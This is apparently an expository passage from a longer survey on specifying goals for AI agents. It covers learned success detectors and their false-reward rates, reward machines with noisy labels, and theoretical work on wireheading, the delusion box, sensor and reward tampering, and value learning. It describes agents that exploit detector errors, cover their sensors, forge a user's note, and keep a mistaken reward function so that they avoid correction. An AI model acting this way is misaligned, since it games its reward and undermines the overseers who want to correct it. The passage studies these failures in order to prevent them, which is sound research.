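To recover the weights this way, the designer has to know which features the judge uses, how strongly each is present and what the judge believes about them. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing any model that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of return function and feedback that the true one can. A complete covering model recovers the correct return function. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true one, so a richer model usually needs more varied feedback or more background knowledge.

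One proposal is to use the internal activity of a large AI model as the covering set of features, because researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to simple linear patterns there. The model would have to be very capable, since a feature such as "this proof is correct" is useful only if the model can distinguish correct proofs from incorrect ones. Such a model may contain information that the judge lacks, and extracting it reliably is an unsolved problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

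The designer needs a second set of features for what the judge believes, and Lang and Forré admit that this is the most speculative part. One suggestion is to tell the model to think like a typical human evaluator and then record its internal activity. But a model can imitate a person in its answers without adopting the person's beliefs internally. Researchers can sometimes detect from a model's activity that a statement is false even while the model is asserting it. Lang and Forré therefore recommend that early experiments use tasks where the information the judge lacks is absent from the observations, so that a more capable model can't infer more from them than the judge can.

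## Raw sensor data and the words in a specification

Sometimes an agent's observations contain the information it needs, but not in the terms that the specification uses. Suppose the cleaning robot gets an arm and a camera so that it can also pick up cups, and its new goal is "eventually, the cup is on the table". In temporal logic this is $\mathsf{F}\,p$, where $p$ stands for "the cup is on the table". One image from a high-definition camera has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers, none of which is the value of $p$.

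If the robot received the positions of the cup and the table as numbers, $p$ would be easy to write. Like the warehouse predicate from Olivieri and colleagues, it would consist of a few inequalities: the bottom of the cup is within 2 millimetres of the table top, and its centre lies between the table's edges. Nobody knows how to write this formula over pixels by hand. Turning on a lamp changes almost every pixel value without moving the cup, whereas lifting the cup by a centimetre changes far fewer values but makes $p$ false.

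The designer therefore has to build or train a labelling function. Let $L(s_t)$ be the true labels at step $t$, let $\hat L(o_t)$ be the labels that the designer's function computes from the observation, and let $R$ be the rule that turns a sequence of labels into a score. The designer means the first of these scores, and the agent gets the second:

$$R\big(L(s_1), \ldots, L(s_T)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R\big(\hat L(o_1), \ldots, \hat L(o_T)\big)$$

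A computer can prove many properties of $R$, but the agent's score depends on cups only to the extent that $\hat L$ does. Olivieri and colleagues note that research on logical rewards usually treats the labelling function as a black box, which they consider prone to errors.

### Where the labels can come from

One solution is to add instruments. The designer can stick printed markers on the cup and the table, use software to find the markers in the image and compute the coordinates of both objects, and then write $p$ over those coordinates. This works well in a laboratory, but in a home a hand may cover a marker, or a guest may bring a cup without one. A scale under the table has a different weakness, because it would register a bag of sugar as readily as a cup.

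A simulator already stores the position of every object in a simulated kitchen, so the designer can compute exact labels from this hidden state with a few lines of code, without instruments. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated world where a program can check an instruction such as "go to the red ball". The robot may not need the labels after training if its policy has learned to work from camera images. But a real kitchen has no hidden state to read, so the same code can't detect whether the robot succeeds there.

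A designer can also train a classifier on images or short videos that people have labeled as successes or failures. The classifier learns to output the probability of success for new ones. Its quality can vary a lot from label to label. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, trained simple classifiers on 1,000 random episodes in a small simulated office. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of events detected, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was 0.94 for the coffee machine, 0.72 for the office where the agent had to deliver the coffee, and 0.59 for the places it had to avoid. Agents that relied on these classifiers didn't reach the best possible performance, even when given a correct reward machine.

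A classifier that detects cups on tables cannot tell whether a drawer is closed. Vision-language models, which take both images and text, could remove this limit. Such a model takes an instruction in ordinary words and some images of the attempt, and outputs a verdict or a probability of success, so one model can judge many tasks.

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, adapted a model of this kind using records of 52,598 robot attempts. The model receives the instruction and ten frames, plus final frames from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. On 268 new attempts by one type of robot, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model classifies correctly, so a model that always predicts success gets 50%.

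The model did worse on robots and laboratories that were new to it. Chen reports the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, which was 0.993 for the familiar robot and 0.890 for 459 attempts from elsewhere. The original model, without the extra training, reached 0.900 on those 459 attempts, so the training gave no visible advantage on unfamiliar robots.

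*FailBench* (2026) covers a wider range, with 13 detectors and 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. Performance depended less on the robot than on what one has to see to judge the attempt. The detectors were nearly perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but close to chance when it depended on contact, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. This is a problem for $p$, because images of a cup on the table and a cup held just above it by the gripper may differ by only a few pixels. Cropping the image to the relevant region improved the best detector by only 2.4 percentage points. A touch sensor in the gripper might help more, but the designer would then be adding instruments again.

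### How many rewards are false

A detector with 95% accuracy sounds good enough to train a robot. Suppose the robot is a beginner and puts the cup on the table in 5% of its attempts. The detector recognizes 95% of the successes and wrongly passes 5% of the failures. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 successes and 950 failures, so the robot gets on average

$$50 \times 0.95 = 47.5 \text{ true rewards} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 950 \times 0.05 = 47.5 \text{ false ones.}$$

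Half of all rewarded attempts are failures. In general, if the robot succeeds with probability $q$, and the detector has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that a rewarded attempt really succeeded is

$$\frac{q\,d}{q\,d + (1-q)\,f}$$

*Guardian* (2025) reports both rates for a vision-language model that detects robot failures. The model correctly classified 91% of successful attempts and 76% of failed ones, so it labeled 24% of the failures as successes. The table shows the formula's results for these rates and for two scores from *FailBench*, given a robot that succeeds 5% of the time. The *FailBench* results are calculated on the assumption that the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures.

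| Detector | Successes recognized | Failures passed | Rewarded attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| *Guardian* | 91% | 24% | 17% |
| Best average in *FailBench* | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| Upper limit for assembly in *FailBench* | 60% | 40% | 7% |

In the last row, a reward raises the chance that the attempt succeeded only from 5% to 7%, so it is of little use. The real figures for *FailBench* may be worse, because its detectors tended to output "success" when the evidence was ambiguous.

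These figures also depend on how the robot fails. *Guardian* detected 96% of the failures in which the robot made no progress. If all of a beginner robot's failures were like that, 54% of its rewards would be true instead of 17%. The share also rises as the robot improves. With the detector from the first row, 95% of rewards are true for a robot that succeeds half the time. For a beginner, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% for 90% of rewards to be true.

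The same thing happens with single labels inside a task. In the simulated office that Parac and colleagues use, two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a machine on the square, and the agent is equally likely to be on any square. The probability that a detection is correct is then only 0.65. For an equally accurate office sensor it is 0.48, because the office is on a single square.

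Applying a detector to every frame makes things worse, because a single false label is enough to satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,p$. Suppose the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame, its errors are independent, and an attempt lasts 200 frames. The chance of at least one false success in a failed attempt is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Bringing this down to 5% would require a detector that makes a mistake on only about one frame in 3,900. A goal with "always" has the opposite problem. If the cup stays on the table for all 200 frames and the detector has a 1% chance of missing it in each frame, $\mathsf{G}\,p$ comes out true only 13% of the time.

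If errors were independent, requiring three positive frames in a row would cut the chance of a false success in 200 frames to about 0.02%. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a shadow that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in the next. The requirement doesn't help when an error lasts for three frames or more. Judging only the last frame stops the chance of a false success from growing with the number of frames, if the task has a clear end and the last frame shows whether it succeeded.

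### Why training makes detector errors worse

False rewards do surprisingly little harm if they are truly random. Suppose the detector passes every kind of failure with the same probability $f$. A policy that succeeds with probability $q$ then earns an average reward of

$$f + (d - f)\,q$$

For the detector in the first calculation, the average reward is $0.05 + 0.9q$. This rises with $q$, so the policy that succeeds most often also earns the most, even though half of a beginner's rewards are false. A learning algorithm does need more attempts to average out the noise. In the calculation with 200 frames, a robot that never succeeds earns 0.87 on average and one that always succeeds earns at most 1. The better policy still earns more, but the small difference makes learning slow.

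Real detectors pass some kinds of failure far more often than others. Suppose that in one out of 20 failures, the robot holds the cup just above the table without letting go. The detector always passes these failures and never passes any other kind. Its false-alarm rate is still 5%, so a test on the beginner's attempts would give the same figures as before. But the optimal policy for this reward is to hold the cup above the table every time, which earns 1 point per attempt, while putting it down properly every time earns only 0.95.

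At first, both behaviours earn the same number of rewards, 47.5 in 1,000 attempts. Training makes both more frequent, and holding the cup in the air is easier than putting it down without knocking it over. If the robot ends up doing this in every attempt, the detector's false-alarm rate goes from 5% to 100%, although nobody has changed the detector. An accuracy figure describes a detector on a particular collection of attempts, and training changes the collection. (The robot in this example leaves its camera alone. An agent that can interfere with its own sensors has even more ways to earn false rewards.)

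Li and colleagues observed something like this with a simulated robot arm. They trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts rewards directly, on recordings of a robot moving boxes and opening drawers. They then trained policies to maximize the predicted rewards. The policies scored highly under the reward model but close to zero under the true labels. The recordings contained few or no successes on some of these tasks, so the model had to extrapolate.

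The designer can collect the attempts that the detector got wrong, label them correctly and retrain the detector. This removes the errors that somebody has noticed, but the robot then trains against a detector whose remaining errors the designer hasn't found yet.

### Learning the words and keeping the rules

The reward model was the baseline in that experiment. The method that gives *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* its name learns only the individual labels and leaves the rest of the specification formal. It has three steps:

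1. A network learns the labelling function $\hat L$ from recordings in which every step has correct labels, such as "red" or "triangle".
2. A person writes the task as a reward machine over those labels.
3. The agent practises. At each step it computes the labels with $\hat L$, updates the reward machine and gives itself the reward that the machine specifies.

The agent never receives a true reward or a true label while it practises. The first test was a grid world with coloured shapes. The recordings were 5,000 random walks of 100 steps each, with five labels: red, green, blue, triangle and circle. One task was to visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one. A random walk completes this about 4% of the time, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from, and the policies trained on it never completed the task. But random walks constantly pass over red squares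 and triangles, so $\hat L$ had plenty of examples. The agents that used $\hat L$ and a reward machine completed the task every time.

Rewards at the end of a long task are too rare to learn from, so the agent also estimates how close it is to each goal. For every label, Li and colleagues train one function that estimates the value of making the label true and another for making it false. Five labels allow about 4.3 billion logically different combinations, and the agent can estimate the value of any of them by applying simple rules to the outputs of just ten functions. It takes the larger of the two values for "A or B" and the smaller for "A and B".

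This makes the estimates less accurate. Suppose a reward of 1 loses 10% of its value with each step of distance, and the agent stands one step from a red circle and one step from a green triangle. The values of "red" and "triangle" are both 0.9, so the estimate for "red and triangle" is also 0.9. If the only red triangle is ten steps away, the true value is 0.35. The agent uses these estimates only for extra rewards along the way. It gains reward when the estimate rises and loses reward when it falls, so it can't build up reward by walking back and forth.

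The simulated robot arm learned nothing without this extra guidance. The researchers had steered the arm by hand to make 350 recordings, none of which shows it deliberately handling more than one box. The new method still learned to pick up three boxes in turn, and did better on this task than any of the recordings. It averaged 0.61 out of 1 on a task where the arm had to find and lift a green box that could be in a closed drawer. The reward model and the two methods that imitated the recordings scored 0 on all the robot tasks.

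Besides needing less data, this design is easier to inspect. A designer can test "the red box is in the left drawer" on its own, but can't tell from a single score for a whole task which part of the judgement was wrong. The experiments don't show that the method works with a real camera, however. The grid world's images are arrays of 8 × 8 × 6 numbers, and the arm's observations are lists of 78 numbers that already include the objects' positions. A hand-written program produced the correct labels for the recordings by reading the simulator's state. Li and colleagues suggest that people could supply the labels instead, and warn that a formal language is unambiguous only once the meaning of its basic terms is settled.

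### Acting on a belief about the machine's state

A learned labelling function usually returns probabilities, but a reward machine takes true or false as input. The simplest solution is to round, counting any label with a probability of at least 0.5 as true. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares such hard labels with two ways of keeping a *belief*, a probability for each state of the machine.

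In the simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't distinguish gold from iron pyrite, which is worthless, but it has a probability that each square contains gold. One nearby square has a probability of 0.6 but contains pyrite. With hard labels, the machine switches to "has gold" as soon as the robot digs there, and the trained robot often went straight from this square to the depot with nothing of value.

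The first kind of belief treats every label as new, independent evidence. If $b_t(u)$ is the probability that the machine is in state $u$, and $P_t(\sigma)$ is the probability of the set of labels $\sigma$ at step $t$, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u'} \sum_{\sigma:\; \delta(u', \sigma) = u} b_t(u')\, P_t(\sigma)$$

where $\delta$ gives the machine's next state. Suppose the robot digs on a square where the probability of gold is 0.3. The probability of "has gold" rises from 0 to 0.3. If it digs there again, it rises to 0.51, and after five times it is 0.83. But the square either contains gold or doesn't, so the true probability is still 0.3. This is the same mistake as trusting five "clean" readings from a jammed dirt sensor. The trained robot dug again and again on one square.

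In another of their environments, a cleaning agent starts in the foyer of a house. It has to make sure the dishes are clean, the stove is wiped and the rubbish is out, and then leave. It can't see the kitchen from the foyer, and there is a small chance somebody has already done each chore. With independent updates, this small chance accumulates at every step. The agent often stayed in the foyer until it assigned a high probability to all the chores being done, without ever entering the kitchen.

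The second kind of belief predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can count two looks at the same square only once. In the gold example, a simple rule changes the belief only the first time the robot digs on a square. In the other three environments, a trained network made the prediction. In all four, agents with this kind of belief did about as well as agents that received the true labels. The gold-digging robot learned to dig on several different squares. Digging once on a 0.6 square and once on a 0.3 square gives a probability of 0.72, if the squares are independent.

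These agents received true rewards during training, so false rewards don't explain their mistakes. Their policies acted on a wrong estimate of the machine's state. In a driving task, for example, the agent's camera faced forward, and agents with hard labels often reversed through a red light. They couldn't see the light while reversing, and a hard label can't represent the possibility that they had just run it. Li and colleagues prove that when an agent observes only part of the state, neither hard labels nor independent updates can always give the right probabilities, even with the best possible labelling model. Predicting the machine's state directly from the history can, but the designer has to train the network separately for each reward machine, on data that contain the machine's true state. The researchers used 2,000 labelled episodes for each of the three environments where they trained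 a network.

Parac and colleagues study a harder version in which the agent doesn't know the reward machine either. It has to infer the task, such as fetching coffee and then going to the office, from noisy labels. In each episode, their method uses the label probabilities to sample ten possible sequences of true-or-false labels. A logic program then searches for a short machine that explains most of these sequences. Each sequence left unexplained adds a penalty, which is larger for sequences that come up often. The agent keeps a belief about the state of this machine, using independent updates. If the belief at the end of an episode too often doesn't match how the episode ended, the program searches for a better machine.

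This worked about as well as giving the agent the correct machine, except on the hardest office task with the noisiest sensors. An older method that treats the sensors' output as correct did much worse as soon as there was noise. In most of these tests, though, only the sensor for the first part of the task was noisy. With detections that were right 80% of the time, the agents could learn to visit three places in order, had more trouble with four, and mostly failed with five. Five detections in a row are all correct only 33% of the time at that rate, so the agent gets few clean examples of a completed task.

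A direct comparison with hard labels had mixed results. When detections were right 80% of the time, rounding at a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every label and the agent learned nothing. A belief needs no threshold, which is an advantage when nobody knows how reliable the sensors are. But since hard labels worked well enough with a suitable threshold, much of the improvement over the older method probably came from being able to leave some sequences unexplained. The older method has to find a machine that fits every sequence, including the wrong ones.

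When every relevant sensor was noisy, the learned machine did better than the correct one. With the correct machine, the small probabilities of falsely detecting coffee and the office added up at every step, as in the calculation with 200 frames, until the agent's belief that it had finished was high enough to end the episode. This belief grew more slowly with the learned machine. So a specification that is correct for true labels isn't necessarily the best one to use with noisy labels.

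### People as the final check

Parac and colleagues allow noise in every label except the one that records whether an episode ended in success. They assume that the agent learns this with certainty, and they suggest that a human supervisor could provide it. Without this label, the agent would have nothing reliable to compare its belief with.

In current research, people still judge whether an agent has found what the words specify. *F2A-ObjectNav* (Mirghasemi and Taheri, October 2026) describes an agent that searches unfamiliar simulated rooms for an object that somebody has named or described. The agent has a component that checks whether it has found the right object, but the researchers didn't use its output to measure success. They counted an attempt as successful if the right object was visible and within 1 metre of the camera when the agent stopped, and people inspected the results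 to decide whether it was the right object. In three simulators, the agent succeeded in 21, 10 and 11 of 25 attempts respectively.

Inspecting 75 attempts is easy, but a robot may need many thousands to learn a task. A designer can instead have people check a random sample of the rewarded attempts. If they check 100 and find 50 failures, the true share of failures is probably between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to show that the detector is inadequate. A single check at the start of training would not have exposed the robot that learned to hold its cup above the table, because it rarely did so then. The designer therefore has to draw new samples as training goes on.

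## Agents that can change their own observations, and goals defined on a world model

The robot that held its cup above the table exploited a mistake in its detector. Many agents can also change what their sensors receive, so they may get a high score without doing the task.

Suppose the cleaning robot has time for one action before its shift ends. The floor is equally likely to be clean or dirty, and scrubbing leaves it clean with probability 0.8. Instead of scrubbing, it can drape a cloth over its dirt sensor, which then always reads "clean". An uncovered sensor reads "clean" with probability 0.9 on a clean floor and 0.2 on a dirty one, so the probability of a "clean" reading after scrubbing is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$.

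| Action | Chance of a "clean" reading | Chance of a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Scrub | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Cover the sensor | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A robot whose goal is a "clean" sensor reading covers the sensor with a cloth. It scrubs the floor instead if its goal is a clean floor and its world model includes the cloth.

Without the cloth in the model, the goal on the floor fails too. Suppose the robot learns from practice what its actions do, and its model has only two states, "clean floor" and "dirty floor". If a share $r$ of the readings after some action are "clean", the model's estimate $q$ of the chance that the action leaves the floor clean has to satisfy $r = 0.9q + 0.2(1-q)$, which gives

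$$q = \frac{r - 0.2}{0.7}$$

For scrubbing, $r$ is 0.76 and $q$ comes out at 0.8, which is correct. For covering the sensor, $r$ is 1 and $q$ comes out at 1.14. A probability can't exceed 1, so the best-fitting value is 1. The model therefore predicts that covering the sensor with a cloth is certain to clean the floor. Because 1 is higher than 0.8, the robot covers the sensor, although its goal is about the floor.

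The impossible value of 1.14 is a clue that something is missing from the robot's model. Even a clean floor should produce a "dirty" reading one time in ten, so the chance of 50 "clean" readings in a row is only about 0.5%. A robot that tests how well its model fits could notice this and look for another state. A sensor that never made mistakes would remove this clue, because a clean floor would then produce an endless run of "clean" readings.

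### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) study this problem for idealized agents with unlimited computing power. They place a *delusion box* between the environment and the agent. The box is a function $d$ that turns the environment's true output into the agent's observation. At first it passes everything through unchanged, but the agent writes the program for $d$ as part of each action. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would reprogram the box.

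The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. Let $P$ be its probability that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it would earn without using the box. Setting the box to produce a constant reward of 1 is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent could earn perfect rewards in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

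$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

For an average reward of 0.76, this threshold is about 0.81. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

The *goal-seeking agent* must produce a certain sequence of observations, and each step of delay halves its value. If producing the sequence takes ten steps without the box and three with it, the agent uses the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. The *prediction-seeking agent* scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it sets the box to produce monotonous observations.

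The *knowledge-seeking agent*, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, is the only one that doesn't use the box all the time. It wrote the box's program itself, so it has little to learn from the output. But this goal is very unusual, and it doesn't help someone who wants an agent to clean a floor. Ring and Orseau don't have full proofs for most of their results, so they present them as "statements" with "arguments".

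They then let the environment change the agent's program. In a simple case where the only alternative program always takes the same action, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. The box already guarantees the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only by losing its program. Similarly, once the cleaning robot has covered its sensor, its score can fall only if someone removes the cloth or changes the robot.

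### The same reward in different environments

Covering the sensor is the best action only if the robot can do it. Alex Turner made a related argument about rewards that depend only on what an agent sees at the moment. If an agent is rewarded for seeing blue pixels and can hold a blue sheet in front of its camera, doing so is the best policy, even though the reward seems to encourage looking at blue things. To discover this, the designer has to know what the agent can do as well as what the reward function is.

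The cleaning robot bears this out. Suppose an attempt to cover the sensor works with probability $c$. If it fails, the robot gets an ordinary reading of an unscrubbed floor, which is "clean" with probability 0.55. Trying to cover the sensor is then worth

$$c + 0.55(1 - c) = 0.55 + 0.45c$$

This exceeds 0.76 only if $c$ is greater than about 0.47, so with a well-protected sensor, the same reward makes scrubbing the best action. But the protection has to keep working as the robot gets better at handling cloths. Otherwise $c$ will pass 0.47 without any change to the robot's goal. A goal defined on the true state of the floor doesn't have this weakness, since covering the sensor leaves the chance of a clean floor at 0.5 whatever $c$ is.

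Turner's argument applies only to rewards based on the latest observation or the last few, and he exempted methods that grade whole sequences. If the history includes the robot's actions, it records that the robot covered the sensor, so $u(h) = E[U(s) \mid h]$ is only 0.5 when the covered sensor reads "clean".

He no longer endorses the post, because it treats a reward function as the specification of an agent's goal. This objection applies to a robot trained by trial and error, which may never try the cloth, but not to one that calculates which action will get the most reward.

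### Utility on whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from the objection that a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to maximize rewards, which isn't what people want from it. An *observation-utility* agent has no reward signal. Its designer gives it a utility function on whole histories of observations and actions, and it uses this function to score the futures it predicts. As the designer may not know the right function, Dewey also defines *value learners*, which are uncertain about it. If $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function given the history $h$, a value learner maximizes the expected value of

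$$u(h) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Suppose the robot is certain that the floor is dirty. There is a 0.5 probability that the owner wants it scrubbed, and a 0.5 probability that she has just waxed it and wants it left alone. Scrubbing straight away has an expected value of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and leaving the floor alone has an expected value of 0.5. If the robot first reads a note in which the owner says what she wants, the expected value is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.9$, so it has a good reason to look for the note.

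The robot might also write a note itself. If the designer's rule for $P(U \mid h)$ treats any note as proof, the robot can forge one that says "leave the floor alone" and then do nothing, which is worth 1.0. If the rule ignores notes that the robot wrote, forgery is worth only 0.5. Dewey's agents can learn any utility function as long as the designer specifies what counts as evidence about it, and in this example the value of forgery depends on that specification.

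Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, examines the incentive to forge the note. An agent that learns values already has some, and these can affect how willing it is to learn new ones. He reports a full solution for agents that use probabilities over utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive for agents in general. In the example, the robot gains from forgery because it raises the average probability of "leave the floor alone" from 0.5 to 1. Reading a genuine note moves the probability to 0 or 1, but the average over the two possible notes stays at 0.5. If a rule keeps this average the same whatever the robot does, the robot gains nothing by forging notes.

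### Utility on a learned model

A designer would find it hard to score every possible history directly. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes doing it in two steps. The agent first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history, where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of the program and is higher for shorter ones:

$$q_0 = \operatorname{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q)$$

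It then averages utility over the possible histories $z$ of the program's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

This is the same kind of average as $E[U(s) \mid h]$, except that the agent has to learn the model instead of receiving a correct one from its designer.

Hibbard got the idea of defining goals on a world model from his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. His motives depend on his model of the dogs, not on what he currently sees. A goal defined on observations can't easily capture this. A post on learned utility functions by Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes an agent that scores points for the paperclips it sees. The agent would spend its time staring at paperclips, because it would lose points whenever it looked away to make more.

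Hibbard tests the proposal in a world with three hidden true-or-false variables that cycle through seven combinations. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It can also replace its observations with any values it likes. Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably learn the correct model. He proves that an agent with this model won't replace its observations, because it needs them to infer the third variable. It can match that variable every time while it observes the other two, but after 70 steps of made-up observations, the random errors would reduce its chance of a match to about 72%.

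Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this with examples, not for a broad class of agents. The proof also relies on chance events. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses nothing by replacing them. It also gains nothing, as long as its model correctly represents that they have been replaced.

The cloth is a problem because the two-state model doesn't represent it correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard's short summary of the idea, acknowledges that model-based utility needs an accurate model but treats this as a minor objection, because agents with bad models will have simpler accidents first, such as trying to dry their hair with a pistol. That is true of a model with many errors, but a planning agent looks for the action with the highest predicted value, and a large overestimate makes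 an action look attractive. A model can be right about 999 actions out of 1,000 and still lead the robot to choose the one it is wrong about. Conjecture describes such a planner as an adversary of its own world model, and notes that this can happen even if the utility function is perfect.

Better learning can also change the utility of a past event. The 2014 book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that a model-based utility has to be a function of the entire history, because the model itself is a function of that history. A history in which the robot covers its sensor and reads "clean" has utility 1.00 under the two-state model and 0.50 once the robot has learned about cloths. This change is an improvement, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

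### Tampering with the goal and with its input

So far, the robot has not changed its utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) also considers agents that can change theirs. *Reward function tampering* means interfering with the program that computes the reward, or with the feedback that trains it. *Input tampering* means interfering with the information that this program receives, as the cloth does.

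They analyse both with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. Influencing a variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if some path of arrows leads from an action through that variable to a reward. If there is no such path, the designer can rule the goal out, however capable the agent is, but finding a path doesn't prove that the agent has the goal.

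If the robot's goal is defined on its readings, its action affects the cloth, the cloth affects the reading, and the reading affects the reward. If the goal is defined on the state of the floor, the reading can affect the reward only by informing the robot's later actions. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent in the second case has only one reason to influence the reading, which is to make it more informative, and the cloth makes it less informative.

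For reward function tampering, they use a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds there, but the reward function starts out paying for rocks. It pays for diamonds instead once the agent passes the user. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. They compare five designs:

| What the agent maximizes | Best behaviour in the grid |
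|---|---|
| Reward from whatever function is in place at each step | sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward from its present function, planning for the effect of later changes | avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Reward from its present function, planning as if nothing will change | doesn't avoid the user or use the tiles, and collects diamonds |
| The intended reward, which it infers from the user's data | visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
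| Reward from the function the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | collects diamonds |

The agent in the first row sums $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$ over future steps $t$, where $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in place at step $t$. The next two agents sum $R(S_t; \Theta_k)$, where $k$ is the present step, so changing the reward function for later steps can't raise the sum directly. But the agent in the second row predicts that a corrected function would make it collect diamonds later, which has no value under its present function, so it tries to keep the mistaken function. The agent in the third row ignores this effect when planning and walks past the user.

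The last two designs learn the goal in a way the agent can't bias, which Everitt and colleagues call *uninfluenceable*. Such an agent may still seek more information, and they warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. An agent that infers the intended reward also needs a rule for interpreting the user's data, and experience can't correct this rule because the agent never observes the intended reward. The value learner's rule about notes had the same weakness.

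For both designs that use the present function, these results require the reward function to be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's goal, the robot might change its goal to gain their trust. Rewards must also depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is installed. For the agent that plans for later changes, the reward functions must also contain no information about what will happen next.

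### Rewards that read the agent's beliefs

To study input tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the agent tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. If the agent also steers by the camera that determines its reward, it has some reason not to cover it, because it needs to see where it is going. A robot that steers by one sensor and gets its reward from another can cover the reward sensor without losing anything useful.

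A reward function on the whole history can always prevent this if some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. They admit that this approach has little practical use, since a designer who knows the policy can just program it.

Their more useful proposal, which comes from Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. The cleaning robot would be rewarded when its model assigns a high probability to a clean floor. They show that an agent that ignores future changes when it plans has no incentive to tamper with its model, provided the reward function stays fixed and the model is private. This solves input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Suppose the model stores a 90% probability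 of "clean" as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of "clean" would then reward the opposite behaviour, although neither the floor nor the robot's belief about it has changed.

Everitt and colleagues don't expect walls or encryption to protect a reward process from ever more capable agents, so their designs remove the incentive to tamper with it. But their analysis is theoretical, and they leave the work of turning the designs into practical algorithms to others. They also assume that a good reward function is already available.

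### When the model changes

A designer who writes the model can make sure that the first number always stands for "clean", but a capable agent will revise or replace its model. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model contains. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term *ontological crisis* for when an agent adopts a new model in which its goal no longer has a clear meaning. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, and its new model may contain no atoms.

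One way out is to define the goal on observations, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this, since designers care about changes in the world and the agent may manipulate a reward signal. He looks instead for a translation $\varphi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, a probability $\varphi(s' \mid s)$ for each state $s'$ of the old one. The old utility function $U_0$ then determines the new one:

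$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

To find $\varphi$, a computer also searches for a translation in the opposite direction, and adjusts both so that each model reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give an answer close to the new model's prediction. The predicted observations should match too.

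De Blanc tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's original model has four squares, but the corridor turns out to have five. The best translation in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The new utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as intended. He calls the method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

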